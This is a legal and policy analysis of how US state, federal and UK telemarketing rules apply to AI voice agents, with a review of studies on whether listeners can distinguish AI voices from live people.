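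The company could reply that the legislature defined only one of the two terms and used it only for the recording. It could also point out that the definition includes human voices that AI has altered, so "artificial" in section 2874 does not simply mean "not human". Some call centers might use software to soften an employee's accent. If every artificial voice is unnatural, an employee whose voice the software significantly altered could not make the announcement, even though a live person would be speaking. A court could accept that result or treat the employee differently.

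The meaning of "the person calling" is also open to argument. Lawyers often use "person" to include companies, and some of California's wording fits that use. Section 2873 refers to a prior agreement to receive calls from "the person calling", and such agreements are usually with a business. If the company is the person calling, it could argue that it speaks through its software just as it speaks through its staff.

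Other wording suggests a human speaker. Section 2874 requires the announcement to name the business "being represented, if any", which suggests that the speaker is someone who represents the business. Section 2872, as FindLaw reproduces it, mentions a person acting as an "employee of a person or corporation". That phrase distinguishes persons from corporations, and only a human can be an employee.

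The state probably has the stronger case on both arguments, and it needs to win only one. Winning would be harder in a criminal case, because courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. According to the summary of AB 2905, it is a crime to violate a California Public Utilities Commission order that implements the section. A civil case would be a safer place for the state to test the meaning of "natural voice".

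### Why Minnesota's wording covers more

The *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025) include a "synthesized" voice message in their definition of the device, unlike California's definition. The word dates from 1987, when computer speech sounded nothing like a person, but it applies however the voice sounds. A voice agent synthesizes its speech, whether through a separate speech program or a single speech-to-speech model.

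In the Minnesota statute, "message" means "any call", according to the copy that the state Attorney General's Office sends to campaigns. That makes it difficult for a company to argue that a conversation is not a message because messages go in one direction. The legislature was probably not thinking about conversations with machines when it added those words in 1994, but they still cover such conversations.

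This also answers most of the argument about live operators. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Prerecorded or Synthesized Voice Messages* requires the operator to come immediately before the message. If a voice agent makes the introduction, its first words are already a synthesized voice message with no live operator before them. The company would have to persuade a court that the software counts as the live operator introducing its own message.

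Minnesota's definition covers only devices that select and dial the numbers. If an employee looks up each number and dials it by hand, then lets the AI do all the talking, the company can argue that it is not using an automatic dialing-announcing device. Manual dialing would slow the company down, which was one of the reasons Justice Coyne gave for upholding the rule. Having the employee only click a button would save most of that time, but it raises a separate question about how much the human must do.

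### The FCC's 2024 ruling

The TCPA does not define "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) settled how the agency itself interprets the phrase. The FCC released the ruling on February 8, less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, and it took effect the same day.

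The FCC reasoned that AI voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". This test depends on where the voice comes from, so an AI voice is still artificial however human it sounds. California's phrase "natural voice" is weaker because a company can argue that it describes how a voice sounds.

Under the ruling, a company also uses a "prerecorded voice" if its AI listens to the resident and picks which recording to play in response, as the lawyers Bagg, Fowler and Kim (2024) explain in *FCC Issues Declaratory Ruling Prohibiting the Use of AI-Generated Voice in Robocalls*. A company therefore gains nothing under federal law by replacing generated speech with human recordings.

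Much of the ruling concerns voice cloning, but the FCC was also considering other uses of AI voices. In its November 2023 request for comments, it had already described AI systems "interacting with consumers as though they were live human callers", which fairly describes a voice agent. A group of 26 state attorneys general then asked the agency to confirm that any AI-generated human voice is artificial, and no commenter opposed the FCC's conclusions.

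The most important part of the ruling for the live-person question is its refusal to exempt technology said to equal a live agent. The FCC wrote that the TCPA does not allow any "carve out" for such technology, and that refusing one would stop unscrupulous businesses from exploiting a supposed ambiguity. Under the FCC's reading, a company still has to meet the federal consent requirement before it calls, even if it proves that its AI agent answers questions, records refusals and behaves as well as an employee. Those facts may help the company in a First Amendment case.

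Even with consent, the caller must identify the business responsible for the call at the beginning of the artificial or prerecorded message. If the call advertises something, the caller must also offer a way to opt out, and the FCC's rules require the consent to be in writing. The ruling applies these requirements to outbound calls, not to calls in which a resident phones the roofing company and reaches its voice agent.

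### Why a human introduction does not supply federal consent

The state rules require consent before the message, while the FCC requires it before the call. When the roofing company's employee introduces the AI and the resident says yes, that consent satisfies Minnesota's rule but comes too late for the FCC's, because the company has already made the call.

The FCC supported its position with an earlier ruling on soundboards, software that lets a human operator play recorded clips. In that ruling, the agency said that having a live agent choose the clips "does not negate" the prohibition on initiating a call with a recorded voice. It applied the same reasoning to AI in 2024, so a human's presence on an AI-voiced call does not by itself make the call lawful.

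A call that a human introduces differs from a soundboard call because the resident hears a live voice first and can refuse before any machine speaks. A soundboard operator may never speak, so the resident may hear a recording from the first word. A company could argue that it initiated the human-introduced call with a human voice and that consent was "prior" because it came before the AI voice. The 1991 Senate report gives this argument some support with its example of a live caller who asks permission before switching to the machine.

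A recent appeals court decision, *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, may also help the company. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026), the committee sent a text message with a video, and the recipient had to press play to hear the recorded voice. The court held on January 13 that sending the text did not count as initiating a call using a prerecorded voice.

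The roofing company could argue that the resident, like the person in *Howard*, chose whether to hear the machine. But the person in *Howard* started the video on their own phone, while the roofing company would start the AI itself after asking a question during a sales call. A court could easily treat that as a call that uses an artificial voice, especially if the company had planned the switch before dialing.

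The TCPA also uses different verbs for different phones. It prohibits "initiating" certain calls to homes and "making" them to mobile phones. The FCC treats the two words as equivalent, but a court that disagreed might decide that a company "makes" a call using an artificial voice whenever that voice speaks during the call, even if a human opened it.

A cautious company could have an employee call first, follow the do-not-call rules, and ask whether the resident agrees to a later call from an AI. If the later call is a sales call, the company should get that agreement in writing. Federal law would then not require a human to introduce the AI call, and the consent would probably satisfy Minnesota law too.

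### How far courts must follow the FCC

For years many federal courts treated the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as binding because the Hobbs Act sends direct challenges to FCC orders to the appeals courts. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that a trial court hearing an enforcement suit must decide for itself what the TCPA means. The trial court should give the FCC's interpretation appropriate respect but does not have to adopt it.

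Trial courts have used this freedom most visibly in disputes about text messages, where they disagree. Orrick (2026) reports that a federal court in Illinois applied *McLaughlin* and allowed a do-not-call claim about texts to proceed. National Law Review describes a Texas judge who looked up what "call" meant around 1991 and also decided that it includes a text. Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows do-not-call claims* describes a Georgia judge who dismissed a similar claim against 1800Flowers.com.

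These cases show how a judge is likely to approach the 2024 ruling, although they do not concern AI voices. The judge will start with what people in 1991 understood by "artificial voice". That should favor the FCC's conclusion, because computer-generated speech existed in 1991 and "artificial" was an ordinary word for it. It is also easier to justify treating a synthesized voice as artificial than treating a text message as a "call".

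The Ninth Circuit had already written in *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), which the FCC quotes, that the term covers humanlike sounds that AI produces. *Trim* was about text messages, so the court did not have to decide whether a voice agent breaks the law. The remark is still a useful sign of how the court, which covers California, reads the term.

No federal court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether a conversational voice agent uses an artificial voice. National Law Review reports that a court dismissed a claim in 2026 because the only caller in the complaint had spoken live, and a live voice is neither artificial nor prerecorded. The court also confirmed that a claim about an artificial voice does not require proof of an autodialer. Federal law can therefore cover a company whose employee dials by hand and lets an AI talk, even if Minnesota's definition does not. The person suing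 would still need evidence that the voice was artificial.

A company with a voice agent can make an argument about calls to homes that it cannot make about calls to mobile phones. The TCPA's provision on residential lines applies to a voice used "to deliver a message", words that do not appear in the provision on mobile phones. The company could say that its agent holds a conversation and does not deliver a message. This argument is weak when the agent calls to make a sales offer, but the FCC's ruling no longer automatically defeats it.

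*McLaughlin* affects the FCC's additional requirements more than the basic point that AI voices are artificial. For telemarketing calls, for example, the statute requires "prior express consent", and the FCC added that the consent must be written. The *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports that a federal court in Maryland rejected the stricter standard. If other courts agree, a resident's spoken yes could be enough for a sales call, although the company would still have to show that the resident gave it early enough.

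A text chatbot falls outside the voice provision. In *Risher v. Adecco*, a job seeker complained about texts from a recruiting chatbot called Mya and argued that it had a "voice" because it imitated human conversation. Manatt's *Chatbot Not a 'Voice' for TCPA Purposes, California Federal Court Holds* explains that Judge Seeborg found the argument "not frivolous" but dismissed the claim because a voice in the ordinary sense makes a sound, and the statute's reference to "prerecorded" voices fits only that sense. The result suggests that the ability to converse is irrelevant under this provision, which covers an AI that speaks its half of the conversation.

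### The request to exempt political calls

The FCC can also create exemptions, and a pending request, if granted, would remove the consent requirement for a large group of AI-voiced calls. On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the agency to allow noncommercial political calls to mobile phones in an artificial or prerecorded voice without prior consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) confirms that the request includes AI-generated voices and would apply to callers generally.

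Club for Growth proposed the same conditions that already apply to noncommercial calls to landlines. Callers could dial each number at most three times in any 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep their own do-not-call lists. The group said it wanted to reach more voters before the November midterm elections, including in more languages. Its president, David McIntosh, told the Associated Press that political speech deserves the same treatment as calls about deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments (carried by ABC News as *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026).

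The comparison has some force, because the FCC has already decided that some calls to mobile phones do not need consent. But people usually expect a call about a package or an appointment they arranged, unlike a call from a political group they have never contacted. The constitutional argument is also difficult. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political callers challenged the same part of the TCPA, and the Supreme Court left its restriction on their calls in place. The Court struck out an exception for calls about government debts because it favored one subject over others.

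Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, opposed the request. Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026) reports that she warned AI calls from a "dark money group" would bring chaos close to Election Day. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organization, told the Associated Press that an exemption could weaken a major deterrent. Some state and federal laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but an enforcer would have to prove something about the call's content. Under the TCPA, it is enough that the voice was artificial and the voter had not consented.

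The most practical objection is that the limit on calls applies to each caller separately, and an election involves many campaigns, committees and nonprofit groups (Rouzer, 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, National Consumer Law Center). If 20 of them had the same voter's number, together they could place 60 calls in 30 days without breaking the limit.

Rouzer also objects that callers would get ten days to act on a request to stop. A voter who asked a group to stop after its first call could receive at most two more from it in that time. The number of separate callers is a bigger problem, because the voter has to refuse each one.

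The reply period closed on October 19, and The Dispute Index listed the request as pending the next day. The midterm elections took place on November 3. As of early December, there was no sign that the FCC had ruled. The request could still matter for later elections, because the FCC's notice does not limit it to the midterms.

### What state rules would still cover

An FCC exemption would remove a federal requirement but leave state law in place. The TCPA expressly preserves state laws that prohibit artificial or prerecorded voice messages, and Magill rejected the argument that it displaces Minnesota's law in a 1995 opinion. A group calling from another state might try that argument again if the FCC had specifically approved its calls, but the argument would still be weak.

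Minnesota's rule would therefore still apply to political calls in an AI voice, to landlines or mobile phones. A group would need either the voter's consent in advance or a live operator to obtain it at the start of the call. The exemption for people with whom the caller has a "current business or personal relationship" might cover some of a group's own supporters, but not voters in general.

Enforcement is less certain. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2023) described a policy, dating from 2004, of requiring at least three signed affidavits before it acts on complaints about political calls. The policy is meant to prevent "mischief by political opponents", but it also means that a complaint from one voter who recognizes an AI voice may not be enough to start a case.

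California has no general exemption for political calls, although tax-exempt organizations may use the devices to contact their own members. A campaign that played a recording to other voters would need a natural voice announcement, including a notice if the recording used an AI voice. But a campaign that used a conversational agent could rely on the gap in section 2871. If the FCC granted the request, a voter in Fresno could receive an AI call on a mobile phone without a human introduction or prior consent, while a voter in Minneapolis who received the same call would still be entitled to a live operator before the AI began to speak.

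## Decide whether a token human satisfies the rule

A company that replaces its operators with voice agents may still have a person click to start each call, choose what the machine plays, or monitor several conversations at once. The company could then claim that a live operator took part. Regulators and courts have judged similar arrangements for years, mostly in cases about software that plays recordings. They have usually found that a person who only controls the machine does not make its voice a live one. Courts have accepted a single click as enough human involvement, but only when the question was whether a machine had dialed the number.

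### How one person runs a soundboard call

A soundboard replaces the operator's voice with recorded clips. The operator listens to the resident, clicks on a suitable question or answer, and can speak directly if no clip fits. The D.C. Circuit explains in *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) that the software also lets one operator take part in several calls at once. The industry also argued that recorded disclosures are always accurate, and that the software lets call centers employ people whom customers might struggle to understand because of an accent or a disability.

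The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces its Telemarketing Sales Rule separately from the FCC and the TCPA. In 2008 it amended that rule to require written consent for sales calls that deliver a prerecorded message. The telemarketer Call Assistant asked the FTC's staff whether the amendment covered its soundboard. It said its agents heard every word the other person spoke, decided on every response, and could interrupt any recording. In September 2009 the staff replied that the amendment did not prohibit such calls, because a live agent controlled "the content and continuity of what is said."

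### Why the FTC's staff changed their position

On November 10, 2016, the staff withdrew that advice. People had complained that the recordings did not answer their questions, that no human spoke when they asked for one, and that some calls ended when they asked a question. The staff had also learned that operators routinely held separate conversations with several people at once. The 2009 advice had treated the soundboard as a substitute for the agent's own voice, which an agent can use for only one conversation at a time.

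At a 2016 meeting, a trade group's representative told the staff that no call center would use soundboards if each agent could handle only one call at a time. The equipment paid for itself only by letting each agent handle more calls.

The staff also concluded that the rule applied because it covers any outbound sales call that "delivers a prerecorded message," and a soundboard plays prerecorded files. A company could address the complaints about divided attention by giving each operator one call. But on the rule's plain wording, even an attentive operator with one call needs the resident's written consent before playing a clip.

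The Soundboard Association, a trade group, sued the FTC over the staff letter. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the agency in 2017 (*Soundboard Association v. FTC*), but in 2018 the appeals court vacated that decision and dismissed the case. It held that the association could not challenge the letter in this way because the letter was not a final agency decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2019 (Mauro and Coyle, 2019, *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*). After the appeal, the FTC told marketers that its staff still regarded soundboard calls as robocalls. The appeals court did not decide whether the staff had read the rule correctly, and the letter did not bind the commissioners.

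### An operator who was "obviously" alive

*Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services, LLC* (2019), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, tested the same technology under the TCPA. Robert Braver sued NorthStar, which sold home security systems, and Yodel, which found customers for it. According to the court, Yodel's computer dialed each number and passed answered calls to agents in India, who pressed buttons in the order set by a script. Every call began with a clip in which "Amy", or another invented adviser, asked whether the person could hear her.

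Braver asked which company was calling. The human operator played a recorded question about whether he was a US citizen. Braver said yes and repeated his question, and the operator played one about whether his home had at least two bedrooms. The operator was listening throughout but had no suitable reply to play.

Yodel and NorthStar argued that exchanging clips interactively does not "deliver a message", the phrase in the TCPA's provision on residential lines. The court disagreed, holding that "a message" includes several messages and that the provision has no exception for human interaction. The decision is therefore a precedent against a company that argues that its voice agent converses rather than delivers a message, although other trial courts need not follow it.

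Yodel then asked the court to reconsider, offering evidence that its agents had listened to calls one at a time and that some conversations had gone much better than Braver's. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma accepted that its earlier order had generalized too far from Braver's call, and corrected a footnote. It did not change the result, because every initial call had opened with a recording that nobody had consented to. The court wrote that the operator "was (obviously) alive" when pressing the button, but no live operator had introduced the recording, so it did not matter how well the agent imitated a conversation afterwards.

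In the same order, the court drew on *Moser v. FCC*, the Ninth Circuit's 1995 decision upholding the TCPA's limits on recorded calls to homes. *Moser* had listed "taped messages introduced by live speakers" among the methods the law left open to callers. That strengthens the Fresno roofing company's argument that consent given to an employee at the start of a call comes early enough. Relying on *Moser* would still be risky, because the Ninth Circuit was explaining why the statute left speakers enough alternatives, not deciding a case about a call introduced by a live speaker.

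Orrick reports that NorthStar settled for $1.85 million. A later settlement barred Yodel from making marketing calls with soundboards unless the people called had given prior written consent.

NorthStar and Yodel had also gone to the FCC. NorthStar asked the agency to exempt soundboards altogether or, failing that, to exempt agents who handled only one call at a time (*FCC Solicits Comments on NorthStar Soundboard Technology Petition*). The FCC's consumer bureau refused in December 2020, reasoning that the voice was still prerecorded even if a live agent chose the clips (*Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions from NorthStar Alarm*, 2020). The bureau discussed only calls to homes, but Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2021) points out that the statute uses the same words, "artificial or prerecorded voice", for mobile phones. The FCC extended this reasoning to AI voices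 in 2024.

### What a click is worth

Callers have had more success with a human who takes even less part in the conversation. The TCPA separately restricts calls made to mobile phones using an automatic telephone dialing system, or autodialer. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit interpreted that term to include equipment that automatically calls numbers from a stored list. This gave companies that called from lists a reason to show that their equipment did not dial automatically.

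LiveVox, a call-center software company, sold a product for this purpose called Human Call Initiator. With it, a clicker agent clicks to launch each call but never speaks to the person called, and a closer agent talks to whoever answers.

In *Meier v. Allied Interstate* (2020), a federal judge in San Diego held that this product was not an autodialer. Troutman's *Put to the Test* quotes the judge's reasoning that an autodialer's essential function is dialing "without human intervention", and that this system could not dial until a clicker agent intervened. The judge also held that connecting the product to LiveVox's larger calling platform did not make its calls automatic. Troutman, a lawyer who hoped the callers would win the appeal, described an "impressive streak" of victories for the product. The streak included earlier decisions by federal judges in Florida and Michigan in lawsuits against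 the debt collector Stellar Recovery.

The FCC's consumer bureau took a similar view of dialing in a 2020 ruling on texting platforms. Kelley Drye's *Beginning of a TCPA Clean-Up* explains that equipment's status as an autodialer depended on whether it could dial random or sequential numbers without human intervention. The same bureau ruled against soundboards that December, so a human's action could keep equipment from being an autodialer but could not make a recorded voice live. The rulings are consistent because dialing rules concern how a call starts, and a click does start a call, but pressing a button does not produce live speech.

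In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court made the click much less important. Noah Duguid had sued Facebook over automated security texts, saying he had never given the company his number. The Court held unanimously that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers it calls. Most companies call from lists of customers or prospects, so their equipment now usually falls outside the definition whether or not someone clicks. The Court also declined to decide cases by how much human intervention a device needs, because every device needs some. In January 2022 the Ninth Circuit relied on *Duguid* to uphold the result in *Meier*.

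*Duguid* did not change the TCPA's restriction on artificial and prerecorded voices or narrow the state definitions. California's definition covers equipment that stores numbers, so an ordinary list is enough. Minnesota's covers a device that "selects and dials" numbers. If the roofing company's software picks the next number and dials it after an employee clicks, the software arguably does both. The company would cite *Meier* and say that the employee dialed. The state could answer that *Meier* interpreted a federal term and that this employee chose only when to click.

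Requiring a click also barely limits the number of calls. An employee who clicks every three seconds can start 1,200 calls an hour, compared with 180 for an operator who spends 20 seconds introducing each call.

### Avatar calls in the United Kingdom

British regulators call soundboards avatar software. In September 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's rules on marketing calls, announced fines for two companies that had used it. According to the ICO's *Warning over robo calls as energy firms fined half a million pounds* (2025), people thought they were talking to "Jo, Helen or Ian" from the UK, but they were hearing lines that voice actors had recorded and agents abroad were playing. The ICO fined a third company in 2026.

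| Company | Calls | Period | Fine | Fine per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Improvement Marketing | 2,449,380 | May 31 to August 31, 2023 | £300,000 | 12p |
| Green Spark Energy | 9,587,050 | May 2023 to May 2024 | £250,000 | 2.6p |
| Thermotech Wall and Loft Surveys | 575,000, often with avatar software | Six months | £240,000 | 42p |

Although humans chose the clips for Home Improvement Marketing's calls, the calls averaged about 26,000 a day, close to what Larry Hall claimed in Minnesota with unattended machines.

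The British regulation covers automatically dialled calls that transmit anything other than live speech, even if a human was involved. The ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2025) to Home Improvement Marketing quotes the definition of an automated calling system as one that can dial a sequence of numbers automatically and transmit "sounds which are not live speech." An actor's recorded voice is human but not live, so the company needed consent that specifically covered automated calls. Its director, Mathew Terry, admitted that "no consent was obtained."

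The complaints show that the listening agents did little to protect the people they called. One person asked the callers to stop on each of at least six calls. Two said the caller cut them off when they mentioned the UK's opt-out register, and one of them thought the woman's voice was familiar from earlier calls. The agents could presumably hear these objections. But Terry's company paid its overseas call center £20 for each "bite", apparently meaning a promising lead, so the agents had good reason to move on when someone objected.

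The ICO's *Green Spark Energy Ltd* (2025) records 497 complaints about that company's calls. Home Improvement Marketing's calls drew another 274, which makes about one complaint for every 15,600 calls across the two companies. Andy Curry, the ICO's head of investigations, said that the technology makes automated calls harder for the public to spot and report. One clue the ICO suggests is a pause while the agent selects the next clip. Replacing the agent with AI could shorten that pause, so a call with no person on it might sound more human.

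In the Thermotech case, the ICO counted only calls to numbers on the opt-out register. Those calls are unlawful without consent whether the speech is live or recorded, so the company could not have avoided liability by arguing that its agents were live callers. The ICO's *Two home improvement companies fined £370,000 for nuisance calls targeting vulnerable people* (2026) also announced a £130,000 fine for a related company, Jacksons Marketing, but did not describe its calls as avatar calls.

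A fully conversational AI might raise a similar problem in the UK to the one in California. The regulation restricts communications "comprising recorded matter", and a company could argue that speech its software composes during the call was never recorded. The avatar cases do not settle that question, because every voice in them was a recording.

### Four questions about the human

These decisions suggest four questions for judging whether a person has a meaningful role in a call: what the person knows, what they can change or stop, how many calls they handle at once, and whether the resident can reach them. The 2009 FTC letter depended on favorable answers to the first two questions. The 2016 letter followed from unfavorable answers about how many calls each person handled and whether residents could get a human response.

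| Arrangement | What the human knows | What the human can change or stop | Calls at once | Can the resident reach the human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundboard, as Call Assistant described it | Every word the resident says | Every response; can interrupt any clip | No limit mentioned in the advice | Yes |
| Soundboard, as the FTC's staff later found it | Parts of several conversations | Choice of clips, with divided attention | Often several | Often not |
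| Yodel's agents | What the resident says | Choice of clips, within a script | One, on Yodel's evidence | Not on Braver's first call |
| Clicker agent | That a call is ready to launch | Whether to launch it | None after the launch | No, though a closer agent answers |
| Operator who introduces a recording | The resident's answer about consent | Whether the recording plays | One | Yes, until the recording starts |

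The first two rows describe the same technology. FTC staff approved it based on a company's description, but seven years later they were reading complaints that described something quite different. An enforcer should therefore ask how a company's operators actually work and check the answers against its staffing records.

A call can do well on all four questions and still be unlawful under the TCPA. Yodel offered evidence that its agents were attentive and handled one call each, but this made no difference because a recording spoke first. The questions are more useful where a law leaves the human's role undefined, as Minnesota's does with "live operator", or where a legislature is deciding what to require. They would also help identify a company that puts an employee on each call but gives them no authority to stop it.

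The plain wording can also be too strict. Suppose a person who cannot speak clearly types every reply, and software reads it aloud. That person understands the whole conversation, controls every word and handles one call at a time, but the voice is still artificial. The Soundboard Association had a fair point about disability, even though its members' business depended on handling several calls at once. A legislature could exempt this person without exempting call centers by requiring the human to write each reply and take only one call at a time.

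### One supervisor and 50 AI calls

Suppose the roofing company assigns one supervisor to 50 simultaneous AI calls. The supervisor sees live transcripts and can listen to or take over any call. If the supervisor divides their time equally, each three-minute call gets 3.6 seconds of attention, including less than half a second during a 20-second introduction.

The last column of the table below shows the largest share of residents who could ask for a human before the requests took up all of the supervisor's time. It assumes that the lines are always busy and that the supervisor spends two minutes with each resident who asks.

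| Calls at once | Attention during a 20-second introduction | Attention during a three-minute call | Residents who can ask for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | 180 seconds | All |
| 2 | 10 seconds | 90 seconds | 75% |
| 10 | 2 seconds | 18 seconds | 15% |
| 50 | 0.4 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 3% |

Nobody can follow a conversation in slices of a second, so the supervisor would probably sample the calls. If the supervisor listened to each line for ten seconds in turn, they would hear part of about 38 percent of three-minute calls, but part of only 6 percent of the introductions, when the resident is supposed to learn who is calling and decide whether to continue.

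If the company's software flags difficult calls, the supervisor doesn't need to divide time equally among all of them. Flagging would help with residents who shout or ask for a manager. It would help much less when the AI fails to detect that it is talking to a child or a confused person, because the software may not flag those calls either.

Even the flagged calls could overwhelm one person. Fifty lines carrying three-minute calls handle 1,000 calls an hour. If 1 percent of residents ask for a human, ten two-minute conversations take up a third of the supervisor's hour, and about one request in three arrives while the supervisor is already helping someone else. At 3 percent, these conversations fill the whole hour and leave the supervisor no time to monitor other calls.

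This supervisor would not satisfy the existing rules either. Minnesota requires a live operator to obtain consent, and California requires a person to make an announcement before a recording is played, so watching an AI do these things is not enough. The FCC considers the AI's voice artificial even if a person is watching.

The company could comply with Minnesota's rule by having employees introduce each call before passing the resident to an AI. If each introduction took 20 seconds, each AI conversation lasted three minutes, and everyone agreed to continue, one operator could keep nine AI conversations going at once, and fifty would take six operators.

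## Test whether people can tell an AI voice from a live person

Residents can catch violations of a live-person rule themselves only if they can hear whether a person is speaking. Listeners can barely distinguish a good voice clone from a real speaker in short recordings, but in recorded conversations they caught most of the AI speech systems that companies offered in 2025. Neither result describes a Fresno resident who answers the phone without expecting an AI or being asked to judge the voice. Researchers have hardly studied that situation, but the little evidence available suggests that few people notice the AI and that some of those who do don't mention it.

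### What the tests measure

In a clip test, people hear short recordings and label each one human or AI. The speaker doesn't respond to anyone, so the test measures little more than how the voice sounds. In a conversation test, people take part in or listen to an exchange of several turns, knowing that one speaker may be a machine. On an ordinary call, nobody warns the resident, who has to think of that possibility while also working out who is calling and whether to hang up. Only a test on ordinary calls would match the conditions in which the rule applies.

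Researchers often report a pass rate, the share of judgments in which people take an AI speaker for a human. A pass rate means little without the same figure for real humans, because listeners also mistake people for machines. Listeners who accept 60% of AI voices and 60% of human voices as human can't tell them apart, but if they accept 95% of the human voices, they often can.

AI voices do well in clip tests, so a company that sells natural-sounding agents has a reason to quote those tests. If a company wants to show that nobody was deceived, it could instead quote conversation tests, where AI voices have done badly.

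### Short clips

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 50 UK listeners in each. The researchers used ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator, to clone the voices of 40 speakers from about four minutes of recordings each, and to create 40 voices with no human original. Listeners heard each voice read one sentence and labeled it human or AI-generated.

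When the experiment mixed clones with real speakers, listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real speakers human, a difference that could be due to chance. When it included all the voices, they called 70% of the clones and 72% of the real speakers human. They called the invented voices human less often, 41% of the time in one experiment and 39% in another.

Listeners judged the same human recordings to be human 81% of the time when they heard them alongside the invented voices, but only 62% of the time alongside the clones. The researchers had removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from all the recordings, including the human ones. This allowed a fair comparison of clean voices, but it may have made the real speakers sound less human than they would on the phone.

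In the experiment with invented voices, listeners rated each voice's trustworthiness before learning that some were AI. They rated the invented voices slightly higher than the real ones, 57.9 against 53.8 out of 100, although they later identified most of the invented voices as AI. An AI agent may therefore earn some trust in the first few seconds of a call even if a careful listener would recognize its voice as AI.

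*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a much larger clip test, a public web game that collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players. About half the clips were real, and the rest were English speech from 138 synthesis systems. Players could replay clips, and the game revealed the answer after each judgment. They correctly identified 71.2% of the AI clips but mistook 35.9% of the real ones for AI.

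In a 2021 version of the game, players flagged 72.9% of the AI clips and accepted 72.7% of the real ones. They kept up with better fakes but doubted more real people. The two versions used different recordings, which may explain some of the change.

The 71.2% average also includes systems that no business would choose today. Players flagged only 61.3% of clips from commercial services, the kind a roofing company would buy. The game showed hard-to-spot systems more often than easy ones, which lowered the overall average. On the other hand, players had chosen to take part and improved with feedback, from 67% correct in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15. Residents get no feedback, and a telephone line carries a narrower range of sound than a web browser, which probably removes some clues.

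*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used speech closer to a real cold call. The researchers wrote openings for four telephone scams, such as a warning from a bank. Two American men and two AI voices read them, once calmly and once urgently, making 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The 22 participants classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly, which the researchers describe as below chance.

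That description is misleading because participants could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as a mistake. Someone who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and tossed a coin for the rest would score 37.5% on average. A separate analysis of correct and false alarms found that participants' ability to tell AI voices from human ones was about zero. This suggests they did no better than guessing, but the conclusion is tentative because the study used so few people and only four voices.

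Participants' explanations are more useful than their scores. They treated pauses and filler words as signs of a person, and one accepted a speaker because "He faltered in the speech at least once." But the researchers had scripted the same hesitations for the human and AI voices. A company can also tell its AI agent to say "um" before giving a price.

### Conversations

AI systems did much worse when people could hear them respond to someone. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded 28 volunteers talking in a studio with nine speech-to-speech systems from 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most conversations lasted 20 to 60 seconds. They asked 397 people online to decide whether the second speaker in each recording was human or a machine. The AI passed as human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, while real people passed 87% of the time in English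 and 70% in Chinese.

In some conversations, the researchers told the system to play a friend or a parent and not to mention its identity. They also threw out recordings in which a system said it was AI. Even with this help, no system came close to the human figures.

The judges listened to other people's conversations, so they couldn't interrupt or ask a trick question. A resident on a live call can do both, which should make an AI easier to detect. But the resident also has to think of replies, may not want to seem rude, and doesn't earn points for a correct answer, which Li and colleagues offered.

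AI has done far better in written conversation. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a study in which nearly 500 people exchanged text messages with a human and an AI at the same time, then chose which one was human. They chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it didn't. They chose LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time with those instructions and 38% without them.

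The AI's words are therefore not the main obstacle to passing as human, at least once someone has told it whom to imitate. A company does much the same when it gives its AI sales agent a name, a job and a way of talking. The result doesn't show that the agent would pass on the phone, because text messages have no tone of voice.

### Why clips and conversations give different results

Developers have come closer to making AI sound human when it reads out one sentence than when it holds a conversation. Reading a sentence takes only a good voice, but in conversation the AI also has to fit its tone, timing and manner to what the other person has just said.

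Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 features of human speech. The systems came close to humans at staying logical and remembering what the other person had said. They scored worst on features such as rhythm, emphasis and emotion, and they agreed too readily. A system told about a plan to travel around Korea for five days might reply, "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

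The researchers also fed two-person scripts to speech-synthesis programs, so no system had to respond live. Judges thought about 36% of these dialogues were human. That was a higher rate than for most of the nine systems but far below the rate for real people, so the voices themselves were still part of why the AI speech failed to pass as human over several turns.

Timing can't explain this result. Before the test, the researchers evened out the pauses between speakers, and they left out many human conversations with interruptions because the systems couldn't imitate them. On a real call, a slow reply or badly handled interruption would have been another clue, so the same systems might have passed even less often.

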